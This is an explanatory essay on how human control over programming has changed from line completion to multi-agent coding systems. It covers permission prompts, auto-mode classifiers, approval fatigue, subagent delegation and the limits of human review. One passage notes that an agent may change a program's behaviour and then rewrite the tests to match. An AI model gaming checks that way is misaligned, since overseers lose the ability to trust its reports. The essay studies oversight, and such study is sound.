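# From prompting to directing agents: how human control over software development has shifted since 2022

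## Four ways of programming with AI, 2022 to 2026

AI-assisted programming is the use of large language models to write, change and check software. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, including source code. GitHub Copilot, the first of these tools to be widely used, went on general sale in June 2022. It suggested a few lines at a time, which programmers accepted or rejected. By late 2026, one person could set a goal for a group of models in which one planned the job and assigned the parts, several wrote code, and another checked the result.

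Between 2022 and 2026, a good deal of programming work moved from people to machines. Two kinds of work matter most for who controls the outcome. *Specification* means saying what the software must do, including in cases nobody mentioned at first. *Verification* means finding out whether the software does that, by reading the code, testing it, running it or proving it correct. Machines first took over typing the code, which falls between the two, and most of the argument since has been about specification and verification.

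### Changing a program without AI

Suppose the owner of a web shop tells a programmer to "let customers cancel an order". A customer orders a lamp and a rug, then presses the cancel button when the lamp has left the warehouse but the rug hasn't. The shop could refuse because half the order is on its way, cancel and refund only the rug, or cancel everything and ask for the lamp back. The owner didn't say which it should do, probably because nobody thought of this case.

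A programmer who notices the gap can ask the owner about it. If the programmer misses it, the code will still do something when that customer presses the button, so the programmer has answered the question without noticing it. Programmers therefore keep specifying what the program does for as long as they are writing it, long after the conversation with the owner has ended.

The rest of the procedure is largely meant to catch mistakes. A team keeps its code in a repository, which stores the project's files and their history. The programmer starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone, and saves changes to it in steps called commits. The programmer usually also writes tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones. The programmer then submits the proposed changes for checking in a pull request. GitHub's *About pull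 requests* describes the next steps: colleagues discuss the changes line by line, automated checks run the tests, the programmer makes corrections, and somebody merges the result into the main version. Examining a change before the merge is called code review, and traditionally another programmer does it.

A colleague who knows the warehouse may still ask about the half-shipped order during review, but the automated tests will miss it unless somebody thought of the case and wrote a test for it.

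### Line completion: GitHub Copilot, 2022

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, launched Copilot as a beta in June 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022). GitHub (2022) released it to all developers on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month. Copilot works inside the editor where a programmer types code. It suggests the next line, or sometimes a whole function (a named block of code that does one job), and the programmer accepts the suggestion with one key press.

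In February 2023, GitHub reported that Copilot generated an average of 46% of its users' code, up from 27% in June 2022. For Java developers, the share was 61%. These figures measure only the amount of code, and a programmer can accept half of every file from Copilot while still making every decision about how the program should behave.

In the web shop, the programmer types the name of a new function, `cancelOrder`, and Copilot suggests four lines of code. They refuse the cancellation if the order's status is "shipped"; otherwise they mark the order as cancelled and refund the payment. The code would be wrong, though it looks right, if the shop kept an order's status as "processing" until its last parcel left. A customer could then cancel after a lamp had shipped in an earlier parcel, and receive both the lamp and a full refund.

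The programmer settles the question here by correcting the suggestion or letting it through. Copilot can't change the file until the programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion, so the programmer approves every change it makes. The programmer also sees all the code being accepted, including the faulty rule in its four lines. The programmer's own tests and a colleague's review come afterwards, as they did before Copilot.

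### Chat: ChatGPT, from November 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Programmers soon found that they could describe a whole function in ordinary words and get back the code with an explanation. They could then copy the code into their editor, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. This is prompt-based programming, in which the programmer asks a model for code in words and decides what to do with each answer.

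The prompt, the text a person gives the model, now mattered a great deal, and writing it well became known as prompt engineering. Programmers learned to paste in the surrounding code, name the language and its version, show an example of the output they wanted, and ask for a plan before the code. People still practice prompt engineering with newer tools, but it now covers different things. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model from November 2026, has sections on approvals, progress updates and work that the model passes to other agents, topics that nobody needed to think about in 2022.

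In that first period, a chat model had no information about a project beyond the text in the conversation. If a programmer requested "a function that lets customers cancel an order", the model had no access to the shop's database or to information about parcels. Its reply could be a question about how shipping worked, a function with a note that it assumed orders shipped as a whole, or a function with the same assumption left unstated. Whoever read the reply could still decide what should happen when a lamp and a rug from the same order shipped separately, but only if they noticed that there was a decision to make.

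Approval is still entirely manual, since the code does nothing until a person copies it into their project and runs it. Checking has become harder, because the programmer may have to read forty lines they didn't write, where Copilot showed four. They see the complete answer, but not alongside the rest of the program, where a mismatch would show.

### The single coding agent, 2023 to 2025

Anyone who programmed by chat spent much of the day copying code out of the chat and error messages back into it. A coding agent makes this copying unnecessary. It is a model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit them, run commands and react to the results.

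The early attempts were mostly experiments. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in such a loop and often got stuck repeating the same steps. In 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called an AI software engineer, and researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent, which worked on real bug reports from public projects. The tools that many working programmers adopted came a year later. In *Vibe engineering*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) dates Anthropic's Claude Code to February 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI to April and Google's Gemini CLI to June. All three run in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

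A model by itself produces only text. What turns it into an agent is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, limits and instructions. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of how OpenAI's harness operates, lays out the cycle:

1. The programmer types a request. The harness combines it with other text: general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permission rules, any standing notes about the project, and the folder in which the work takes place.
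2. The harness sends all of this to the model.
3. The model replies in one of two ways. It produces a message for the programmer, or it produces a tool call, which is a request to run a certain command or change a certain file.
4. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the output to the end of the text.
5. The harness sends the longer text to the model again, and the cycle repeats from step 3. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.
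6. When the model replies with a message and no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the programmer.

Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. When the window fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, and advises people to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of each session. A rule like "never refund goods that have left the warehouse" may disappear if it was only typed early in the conversation, so it matters where a specification is written as well as whether anyone wrote it.

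People exercise control mainly at step 4. Before the harness carries out a tool call, it can show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode shows this prompt before every file edit and every command. Another mode allows edits without a prompt but still requires approval for most commands. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan but doesn't change the source files. In auto mode, a classifier automatically sorts most actions by risk in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the person sees far fewer prompts. Auto mode is a form of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking a person about each action. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default when someone opens an ordinary terminal session.

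The person can also intervene by stopping, correcting or redirecting the agent while it works. In Claude Code, pressing one key stops the agent immediately, and a correction typed while it is busy reaches the model before its next step. The harness also keeps copies of files so that a person can undo edits, but it cannot undo actions on outside systems such as a live database. Only records of real use can show how often people use these controls.

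The web shop example suggests that a programmer can approve every action and still not control the result. A permission prompt only covers whether the agent may edit the file that handles orders, which the programmer has to allow for the agent to do the task. A classifier that screens for dangerous actions would treat an edit that makes refunds too generous like any other edit. The programmer can therefore approve thirty actions without the question about the lamp ever coming up.

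A programmer might type "let customers cancel an order". The agent searches the repository, reads the code for orders and finds that every item has its own shipping date, which the chat model didn't know. It could then ask the programmer what to do when only some items have shipped, because Claude Code includes a tool for asking the user questions. In plan mode, it would first write out the rule it intended to use, and a programmer who read the plan would have a fair chance of noticing if the rule was wrong. Otherwise the agent chooses a rule itself, such as cancelling and refunding only the items that haven't shipped. It writes the function and tests for it, runs the tests, corrects two mistakes, runs the tests again and reports that everything passes.

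The passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent based both the tests and the code on the same reading of the request. They show that the code fits that reading, but not whether the shop's owner would have chosen the same rule. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses the milder example of a "like" button, where the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns its work, and the programmer then tries it out by hand. That is usually enough for a like button. To catch the wrong refund by hand, the programmer would have to think of placing a test order for two items and shipping one of them, and a programmer who thought of that would probably have mentioned it in the request.

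So the model often settles the question, and the programmer can overrule it afterwards. The programmer sees a running list of actions, a closing message, and a diff, which shows the changed lines. The rule is somewhere in the diff, perhaps on line 60 of 300.

### Vibe coding and supervised use

Some people don't read the diff at all. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this habit "vibe coding" in a post on X (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading the diffs and pasted error messages back without comment until the errors went away. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

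Vibe coding is building software by prompting, without reading the code that results. In *Vibe Coding*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) distinguishes it from what he calls agentic programming, in which a model may write every line but programmers still review the code and care about its internal structure. Willison proposed the name "vibe engineering" for supervised work of this kind in October 2025, and noted the following February that "agentic engineering" was winning out. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, also defines vibe coding by the lack of review. He describes supervised use as starting with a written specification and ending with the programmer reviewing the code as strictly as a colleague's and rejecting anything they can't explain.

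The tool can be the same in both cases. Someone vibe coding the web shop would ask for a cancel button, click it on a test order, see the order vanish and move on. The code would handle half-shipped orders in some way, but no person would have read it. That may be sensible for a shop with three customers who are all friends. Fowler thinks vibe coding is best for disposable software with a small audience, and warns that the user may not notice the errors.

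The term has since spread well beyond its original meaning. Fowler complains that many people now use "vibe coding" for any work in which a model writes the code. It therefore helps to check which meaning a survey or news story uses, since it may group programmers who read every line with those who read none.

### Multi-agent systems, 2026

A long job fills a single agent's context window. In February 2026, Osmani estimated that an agent got perhaps 60% of the way through a complex task before it began to mix up details from different steps. He offers no measurement for this impression, but it explains why dividing the work is attractive. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job, and at least one model assigns, coordinates or checks the work of others. The lead agent splits up the job and assigns each part to a subagent, which carries it out.

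Claude Code already had a simple form of this, and some developers had built more elaborate ones from scripts. In early February 2026 Anthropic added "agent teams", which *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) described at their release. Anthropic uses "subagent" only for a helper that works alone within the main session and reports back when done. It calls the members of an agent team "teammates". These are separate, full sessions that share a task list and can message each other. Both kinds are subagents in the general sense.

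Delegation begins when a person makes an ordinary request to the lead agent. The lead breaks it into tasks, some of which can't start until others have finished, then starts the helpers and writes each of them a brief. According to Anthropic's manual for agent teams, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each helper receives the project's standing instructions and the lead's brief, but not the lead's conversation with the person. If the shop's owner mentioned to the lead that refunds had been a sore point lately, the helper who writes the refund code will know this only if the lead put it in the brief.

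Each helper then runs its own agent loop, if necessary in its own copy of the repository so that agents don't overwrite each other's edits. When the helpers finish, they return condensed results to the lead agent. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent in the company's narrow sense returns only its final message to the agent that started it, without the files it read or the commands it ran. The lead agent combines these results and writes a report for the person.

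Approval requests in an agent team still formally go to a person. Anthropic says that teammates' permission prompts appear in the lead's session, where the person must answer them, and that one agent can't give consent for another. The classifier in auto mode treats a message such as "the user has approved this" as untrusted when it comes from another agent. But teammates start with the lead's permission mode, so turning off prompts for the lead also turns them off for the whole team. The manual also suggests approving common operations in advance, because a team can produce an annoying number of prompts.

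Since the launch, Claude Code has dropped the lead's review of teammates' plans. In February, Osmani described how a teammate with a risky task could be made to plan first, and the lead would accept or reject the plan. According to the current manual, Claude Code now approves such a plan as soon as it arrives. The teammate's later edits and commands are still subject to the usual permissions. For the web shop, reviewing the plan matters more than checking those later steps, because the plan is the one document in which "refund the whole order on cancellation" would stand out.

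In the cancel button example, the lead assigns the database work to one subagent, the refunds to a second, the web page to a third and the tests to a fourth. The first finds the separate shipping dates and makes it possible to cancel part of an order. The second is told to "refund the customer when an order is cancelled", so it refunds the full amount. If the lead or the tester compares the two, it finds the contradiction and one of the models resolves it. Otherwise, the customer gets a refund for the lamp and keeps it. The problem is harder to notice if all four agents apply the same rule and every test passes, but the owner would have rejected that rule.

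The second subagent could not have asked the owner directly, because Anthropic removes the tool for questioning the user from ordinary subagents, whatever their configuration. A subagent with a doubt can make a choice itself or mention the doubt in its final message for the lead to pass on. The doubt reaches the owner only if both the subagent and the lead include it in their summaries. Teammates are more accessible, since a person can open a teammate's session and write to it, but the person first has to suspect that something there needs attention.

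The scale increased again in late May 2026, when Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) presented "dynamic workflows", in which the model writes a script that starts the agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that the script contains the plan and can run dozens to hundreds of agents, whereas the lead agent in a team works out the next step as it goes along. Before a workflow runs, a prompt can show the person the planned phases and let them read the script. In manual mode, this prompt appears before every run unless the person has waived it for a workflow they reuse. In auto mode it appears only before the first launch, and in the mode that bypasses permissions it never appears. By November, the largest published example was a mathematical proof that used one lead agent and 999 helpers, described in Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent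 teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

Models can also check work. *Building effective human-agent teams* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends pairing an agent that does a task with a second that examines the work before any person sees it. For the half-shipped order, the second agent helps only if somebody has given it a standard that covers the case. A more promising approach comes from one of Anthropic's engineering teams, which used agents to work through a long backlog of tasks. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that called for human input. They then taught the agents to bring such decisions to a person. An agent trained this way might well stop and ask about the half-shipped order. However, people had to review every decision before the agents could learn this, and the account comes from the company that sells the agents.

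### How the four ways coexist

None of these ways of working has replaced the ones before it, and a programmer may use all of them in one afternoon. GitHub still sells inline suggestions and chat under the Copilot name, along with an agent that works in the editor, another that works on GitHub's servers, and an app for running several agent sessions in parallel. GitHub says the agents typically need human approval for sensitive actions such as merging a pull request.

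Using more agents does not always give better results. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reported that, in comparisons across several corporate customers, one agent with good instructions frequently beat a design with subagents on quality, and often cost less and answered faster. The article is mainly about agents that serve a company's customers, so its findings may not fully apply to programming. But the manual for agent teams similarly describes a single session as more cost-effective for routine coding tasks, and teams as poorly suited to tasks that must be done in sequence or that involve the same file. Anthropic still recommends subagents for work that splits into parallel parts and for jobs too large for a single context window.

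The table shows the half-shipped order under each way of working, assuming the person uses the tool as intended and reads what it displays.

| | Line completion | Chat | Single coding agent | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative tool | GitHub Copilot, June 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude Code and Codex CLI, 2025 | Agent teams in Claude Code, February 2026 |
| Who settles the half-shipped order | The programmer, by accepting or correcting a line | The programmer, if the answer reveals the assumption | Often the model, unless it asks or the programmer reads the plan | Often a subagent or the lead; the question may never reach a person |
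| Who approves actions | The programmer, by key press | The programmer, by copying and running the code | The programmer or a classifier, depending on the mode | The same, with one choice of mode covering the whole team at the start |
| Who checks the result | The programmer, tests, a colleague | The programmer, tests, a colleague | The agent's own tests, then the programmer and perhaps a colleague | Other agents, then the person and perhaps a colleague |
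| What the person sees | Every line, before it enters the file | The whole answer, outside the program | A list of actions, a closing message and a diff | The lead's summary, with details on request |

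## What counts as control: the conceptual arguments

People who argue about whether programmers still control their software often mean different things by "control". The owner of a web shop might approve every edit an agent makes and still not know that the cancel button refunds orders that have already shipped. One observer would say the owner was in control because nothing happened without permission, while another would disagree because the shop now gives refunds the owner never intended.

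### Five kinds of control

It helps to distinguish specification, verification, intervention, authorization and accountability. *Authorization* means deciding what the agent may do, such as edit a file, run a command or merge a change. *Accountability* means answering for the result, whether to customers, an employer or a court.

A person can keep one of these forms of control and lose another. Osmani quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who watches an agent's output stream past but says he doesn't read most of the code. Steinberger can still stop an agent if he notices it going wrong, so he keeps intervention but gives up much of the verification. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who writes detailed plans and leaves 20 to 30 agents to work on them for hours. Chen ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code,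 though an automated gate checks it before the merge and Chen steps in when an agent gets stuck. Chen keeps specification, at least for what the plans cover, and leaves most of the verification to machines.

A person may also still be able to verify work without being able to intervene in time. If the shop's owner checks a sample of refunds every Friday, the check may well expose the faulty rule, but Monday's refunds will already have left the account.

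Accountability is the hardest kind of control to hand over. Osmani argues that whoever merges a change owns it, because a model can't be on call. Being accountable for code doesn't change what the code does, but it gives people a reason to keep the other kinds of control. Someone who has lost those still takes the blame for failures but has no means to prevent them.

### Has control only moved up a level?

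Early programmers wrote a processor's instructions by hand, in machine code or the more readable assembly. Compilers, which translate code in a language such as Fortran or C into machine code, made most of that work unnecessary. Few programmers now read what a compiler produces, and hardly anyone thinks they have lost control of their software as a result. Haldar, in *LLMs are compilers*, sees the same thing happening again, with the prompt as the program and ordinary code as the output. He quotes a 2023 post by Karpathy, who called English "the hottest new programming language". On this view, giving up choices that seldom mattered leaves programmers more time for the ones that do.

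The most common objection is that a model may produce different code each time it receives the same prompt. duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes Fowler recalling that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar answers that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and can do the same with models by using detailed specifications, tests and feedback. Identical output would certainly not help if it contained the same wrong refund rule every time, but Haldar's remedy depends on someone having already said in detail what the software should do.

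Keles, in a blog post on the comparison, puts the difference there. Even a model that never made an outright mistake and always produced a plausible version of what the person asked for, he argues, would have to choose among many programs that fit the request. Compilers also make choices, such as where to place the code in memory, but whatever they choose, the program must behave as the definition of the programming language requires. English has no such definition, so a model told to "let customers cancel an order" can choose the refund amount, while a compiler can choose only where the processor holds that amount.

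The security company Trail of Bits makes a similar case with a small experiment in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025). Three leading models translated a C function that adds one to a number into Python, and all three produced the same obvious translation. Integers in C have a maximum size, and the language doesn't define what happens when a program exceeds it, whereas Python just produces a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, which seems too strict because C allows any result in that case, including Python's. Still, the original programmer may have relied on what one particular compiler did, and the models had no way of detecting that. A careful programmer can at least look up this gap in C's definition, but no reference lists the gaps in an English instruction such as "let customers cancel an order".

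The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to programming in ordinary language decades before it was practical. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argued that people and machines do not divide a fixed amount of work, because communication between them is also work. Changing how they communicate can therefore increase the work on both sides. Formal languages keep it manageable because a few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense. Dijkstra wrote that the "naturalness" of a native language comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". The owner's request makes sense, but it is incomplete, and the gaps are not obvious.

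Dijkstra also expected natural-language programming to fail, but agents now turn English into working software every day. His point about the person's share of the work doesn't depend on that forecast. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez tested that point in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), using Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns tasks to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited readers to have an agent build the program from it in any language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code: lists of database fields, a formula for the delay before a retry, and algorithms in pseudocode. When she asked Claude Code to build a Haskell version from it, the result had several bugs. Even when the program ran without error messages, it made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty repository.

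This was one attempt, in a fairly uncommon programming language, and models have improved since. Gonzalez also reports that the specification was a sixth as long as OpenAI's version of the program, so using English did save some writing, though someone apparently still had to decide details such as the retry delay.

### Vague requests between people

The best reply to Dijkstra is that human teams have always worked from vague requests, as Haldar argues in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*. He accepts the case for precision in operating systems and compilers, but thinks most software today is different. Managers write their requirements in ordinary language, programmers turn them into something that runs, and everyone finds out what they wanted by looking at the result. Haldar points out that if the requirements were ever complete, managers could hand them over and wouldn't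 need to talk to the engineers again.

He is right that vagueness is nothing new, since the shop's owner was just as vague with a human programmer. But a programmer who writes refund code by hand has to think about refunds, at least briefly, and may ask the owner about them. Keles thinks the novelty is how directly a model turns a vague request into running code, which lets people leave real choices to it and react only to the outcome. This is a difference of degree, since an agent can also ask, and a programmer in a hurry may not.

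Haldar's defense relies on people reviewing and correcting each version. An owner who does that keeps a good deal of control over the specification, however vague the first request was. The comparison with a human team becomes much weaker if agents settle hundreds of questions about the specification between reviews.

Comparing an agent to a compiler works well for some jobs. If an agent translates a program into another language and a thorough set of tests compares the two versions, the old program determines most of what the new one must do, so the person loses little control by not reading the code. The comparison works less well for a new feature such as a cancel button, because no existing program defines how it should behave and the model decides whatever the person leaves open.

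### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a later example. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user. They treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

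The table applies their levels to the cancel button.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | What the user can do | The half-shipped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user | Direct the work and approve each suggestion | The owner has to work out the rule |
| 2, collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, do some of the work, take over at any time | The owner can change the rule in the plan or the code |
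| 3, consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Answer questions, pause the agent, request changes | The agent should ask the owner for a preference |
| 4, approver | The agent | Resolve blockers and approve consequential actions | The agent picks a rule, and asks only if it treats refunds as consequential |
| 5, observer | The agent | Read the logs and shut everything off | The owner may find the rule in the logs |

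Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve requests without much thought. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) calls this approval fatigue, where all the prompts feel the same, whatever they are about. He mentions a feature of OpenAI's Codex that passes some approvals to a second agent. This spares the person those prompts, but it also gives the second agent the authority that the prompts were meant to keep with the person.

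Real tools don't fit neatly on one level. Claude Code in auto mode requires few approvals, as at level 4, yet the person can interrupt it with one key and edit the files directly, as at level 2. A single number can't show that the person no longer authorizes most actions but can still intervene. Osmani prefers two scales, one for how far a single agent goes without a person and one for how many agents run and who coordinates them.

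The scheme has a bigger problem with agent teams. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and they explicitly include other AI agents. A subagent that clears every step with its lead agent would therefore have low autonomy by their definition, even if no person had checked the work for hours. It's worth checking whether the user is a person before treating a low level as a sign of human control.

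They also propose measuring an agent's level by giving it tasks to do alone, then adding more help until it succeeds. This shows the least help the agent needs, but its users may give it less.

### Bainbridge on watching machines

At the higher levels, a person mostly watches. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people do this badly. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed.

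Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and better automation gives operators less practice. They also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training people.

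If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good basis for saying which of those decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task".

Some of these points apply to programming better than others. The half-hour limit fits someone watching an agent work or clicking through permission prompts, but it fits someone reading a diff less well, because they have plenty to look at. A reviewer can also leave a diff until tomorrow, although a long queue adds some time pressure, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act. Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Judging a result is also often easier than producing it. For example, an owner who couldn't write the refund code can still place a test order and check how much money comes back.

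The argument about skill seems to apply more directly. Bainbridge reported a worry that the operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later operators would never acquire. Many of the programmers who now supervise agents learned by writing code themselves, and it isn't obvious that people who start out with agents will learn enough to check them. Researchers have begun to test this in a controlled experiment on skill formation. The problem has lasted in other industries, where *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable over three decades but the ironies remained.

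### How much code can one person review?

Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to keep up with code review because a senior engineer happened to read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents write code far faster than anyone can read it, so the limit on how much a team can ship has moved from writing code to being confident that it is right.

For example, if a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for two hours a day, they cover 600 lines. If agents write 6,000 lines a day, that is 10% of the output. Reading all of it would take 20 hours a day, or ten such reviewers.

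The reading speed comes from a 2006 Smart Bear Software study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, summarized in MentorCruise's *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft*. Reviewers found defects best at under 300 lines an hour and did much worse after 60 to 90 minutes, so the two hours in the example should be split into two sessions. Reading at 500 lines an hour, the upper limit of what the study rated as good, would raise the share to about 17%. Reading for eight hours at 300 lines an hour would raise it to 40% if the reviewer stayed attentive all day, which is unlikely. Whatever the starting figures, the share halves each time the agents' output doubles.

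Lines of code are a crude unit, since ten lines of refund code may deserve more attention than a thousand lines of page layout. Code from an agent may also take longer to read than the code at Cisco did. Osmani points out that agents usually discard their reasoning after producing the diff, so the reviewer has to work out why the agent made the change that way. He suggests that agents attach a record of their goal and the options they rejected.

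Reviewers have much more code to check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. According to Engineering Enablement's *What are code reviews even for*, lines per change at Meta rose 106% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%, which together imply roughly three times as many lines per developer. Osmani also cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells products in this market, as Osmani acknowledges, but longer reviews and more unreviewed merges are what one would expect when developers produce so much more code.

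### Three ways to close the gap

A team that can't read everything can write less, check the code by other means, or read only part of it.

The simplest option is to produce less code. Armin Ronacher's *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) cites the open-source project Pi, whose maintainers automatically close pull requests from people they don't already trust. Bainbridge made a similar argument in 1983: if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate the person can follow, even when that isn't the most efficient method. This reduces output. For example, agents that could write 6,000 lines a day might have to write only 600.

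That loss may be smaller than it looks, because more code doesn't mean proportionally more useful software. Osmani cites the analytics company GitClear, which found that daily users of AI produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than a year earlier. He summarizes this as four times the code for a tenth more value, but the two figures have different baselines and can't be combined this way. The difference in code output may also exist because strong programmers were more likely to become daily users.

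Checking the code by other means keeps output high. Tests can easily run on 6,000 lines a day, and Trail of Bits wants tools to prove that a model's change preserves the intended behavior. But tests and proofs only compare the code with what somebody has specified. A valid proof that the shop refunds the full price of every cancelled order would not stop the shop from losing its lamps.

The choice of check also matters. Trail of Bits describes a developer who used Claude to fix a crash in one of the company's tools. The crash disappeared, but so did the tool's output, and the existing tests failed. Those tests were useful because they predated the change. Osmani warns that an agent may change the program's behavior and then rewrite the tests to match, so he recommends reading changes to the tests more carefully than the code.

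Other models can also review the code. Osmani reports a trial in which an engineer ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one of the four. Osmani takes this as a reason to use reviewers that differ from each other. The inference is reasonable, but the count doesn't show how many of the flags were real faults or what all four reviewers missed. Osmani also says that a model rarely detects a requirement nobody wrote down. A team that relies on tests, proofs and models therefore gives up the person who might have read the refund code and thought of the half-shipped order.

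Reading selectively keeps a person on the changes that could do the most damage. Osmani would give a configuration change an automated style check and a glance. A change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that part of the system. Willison (2026) reports that the Claude Code team does something similar. People still review critical changes, while the team relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers. He also quotes an article about the team's practice by Osmani and two co-authors, who call whether a human read the code an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

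The benefit depends on how well the team sorts the changes by risk. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the code will see about a tenth of the serious faults. If the riskiest tenth contained 60% of them and the team could identify it, the same two hours of reading would cover 60%. But a change titled "Add cancel button to order page" could easily end up in the low-risk pile by mistake, and unless the team also read some of that pile, it would learn of such mistakes only from its customers.

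Selective reading also leaves a team knowing less about its own software. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ronacher recalls that anyone who wanted to change a colleague's code used to have to read it and ask questions first. He concedes that much of this was wasted time, but says some of it was how programmers came to agree on how the system worked. A team that reads a tenth of its code does less of this reading and questioning, and will probably find it harder to judge which tenth to read.

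## Controlled experiments with programmers

Researchers can test the effect of an AI assistant by randomly assigning programmers to work with or without it. Comparing people who chose for themselves is less reliable. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of records from real sessions with coding agents, vibe-coded commits introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone. Vibe coding may have caused the higher rate, or people may reserve vibe coding for projects whose security they don't much care about. Random assignment rules out the second explanation because programmers' preferences no longer affect who gets the assistant.

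Many of these experiments were designed to measure speed, but they are also useful for studying control because the researchers had to decide who would specify the task and who would check the result. A large time saving means less if somebody else did both jobs beforehand.

### A timed task with the tests supplied

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The researchers gave Copilot to 45 programmers chosen at random, while the other 50 worked without it. Both groups could search the web. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

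Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89%, so the saving was probably real but its size was very uncertain. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot.

In the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues, the instructions listed what the server should return in each case, including the error code for a missing file. Participants also got twelve tests that they could read but not change, and the clock stopped when their code first passed all twelve. This left them little to specify, and reading code that already passed the tests could only cost them money. The researchers didn't examine code quality, and they acknowledged that Copilot could lower it if programmers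 paid less attention.

Most later experiments on speed had similar results. According to the survey of earlier research in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), several found that programmers worked faster with AI, while a few found no significant difference or found that programmers spent a lot of time verifying the output.

### Security faults and misplaced confidence

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model with 14 who worked without one. About two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals. They had up to two hours for five short tasks, could search the web, and decided for themselves when their code was good enough. The researchers graded the answers for security as well as correctness.

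| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message cryptographically | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

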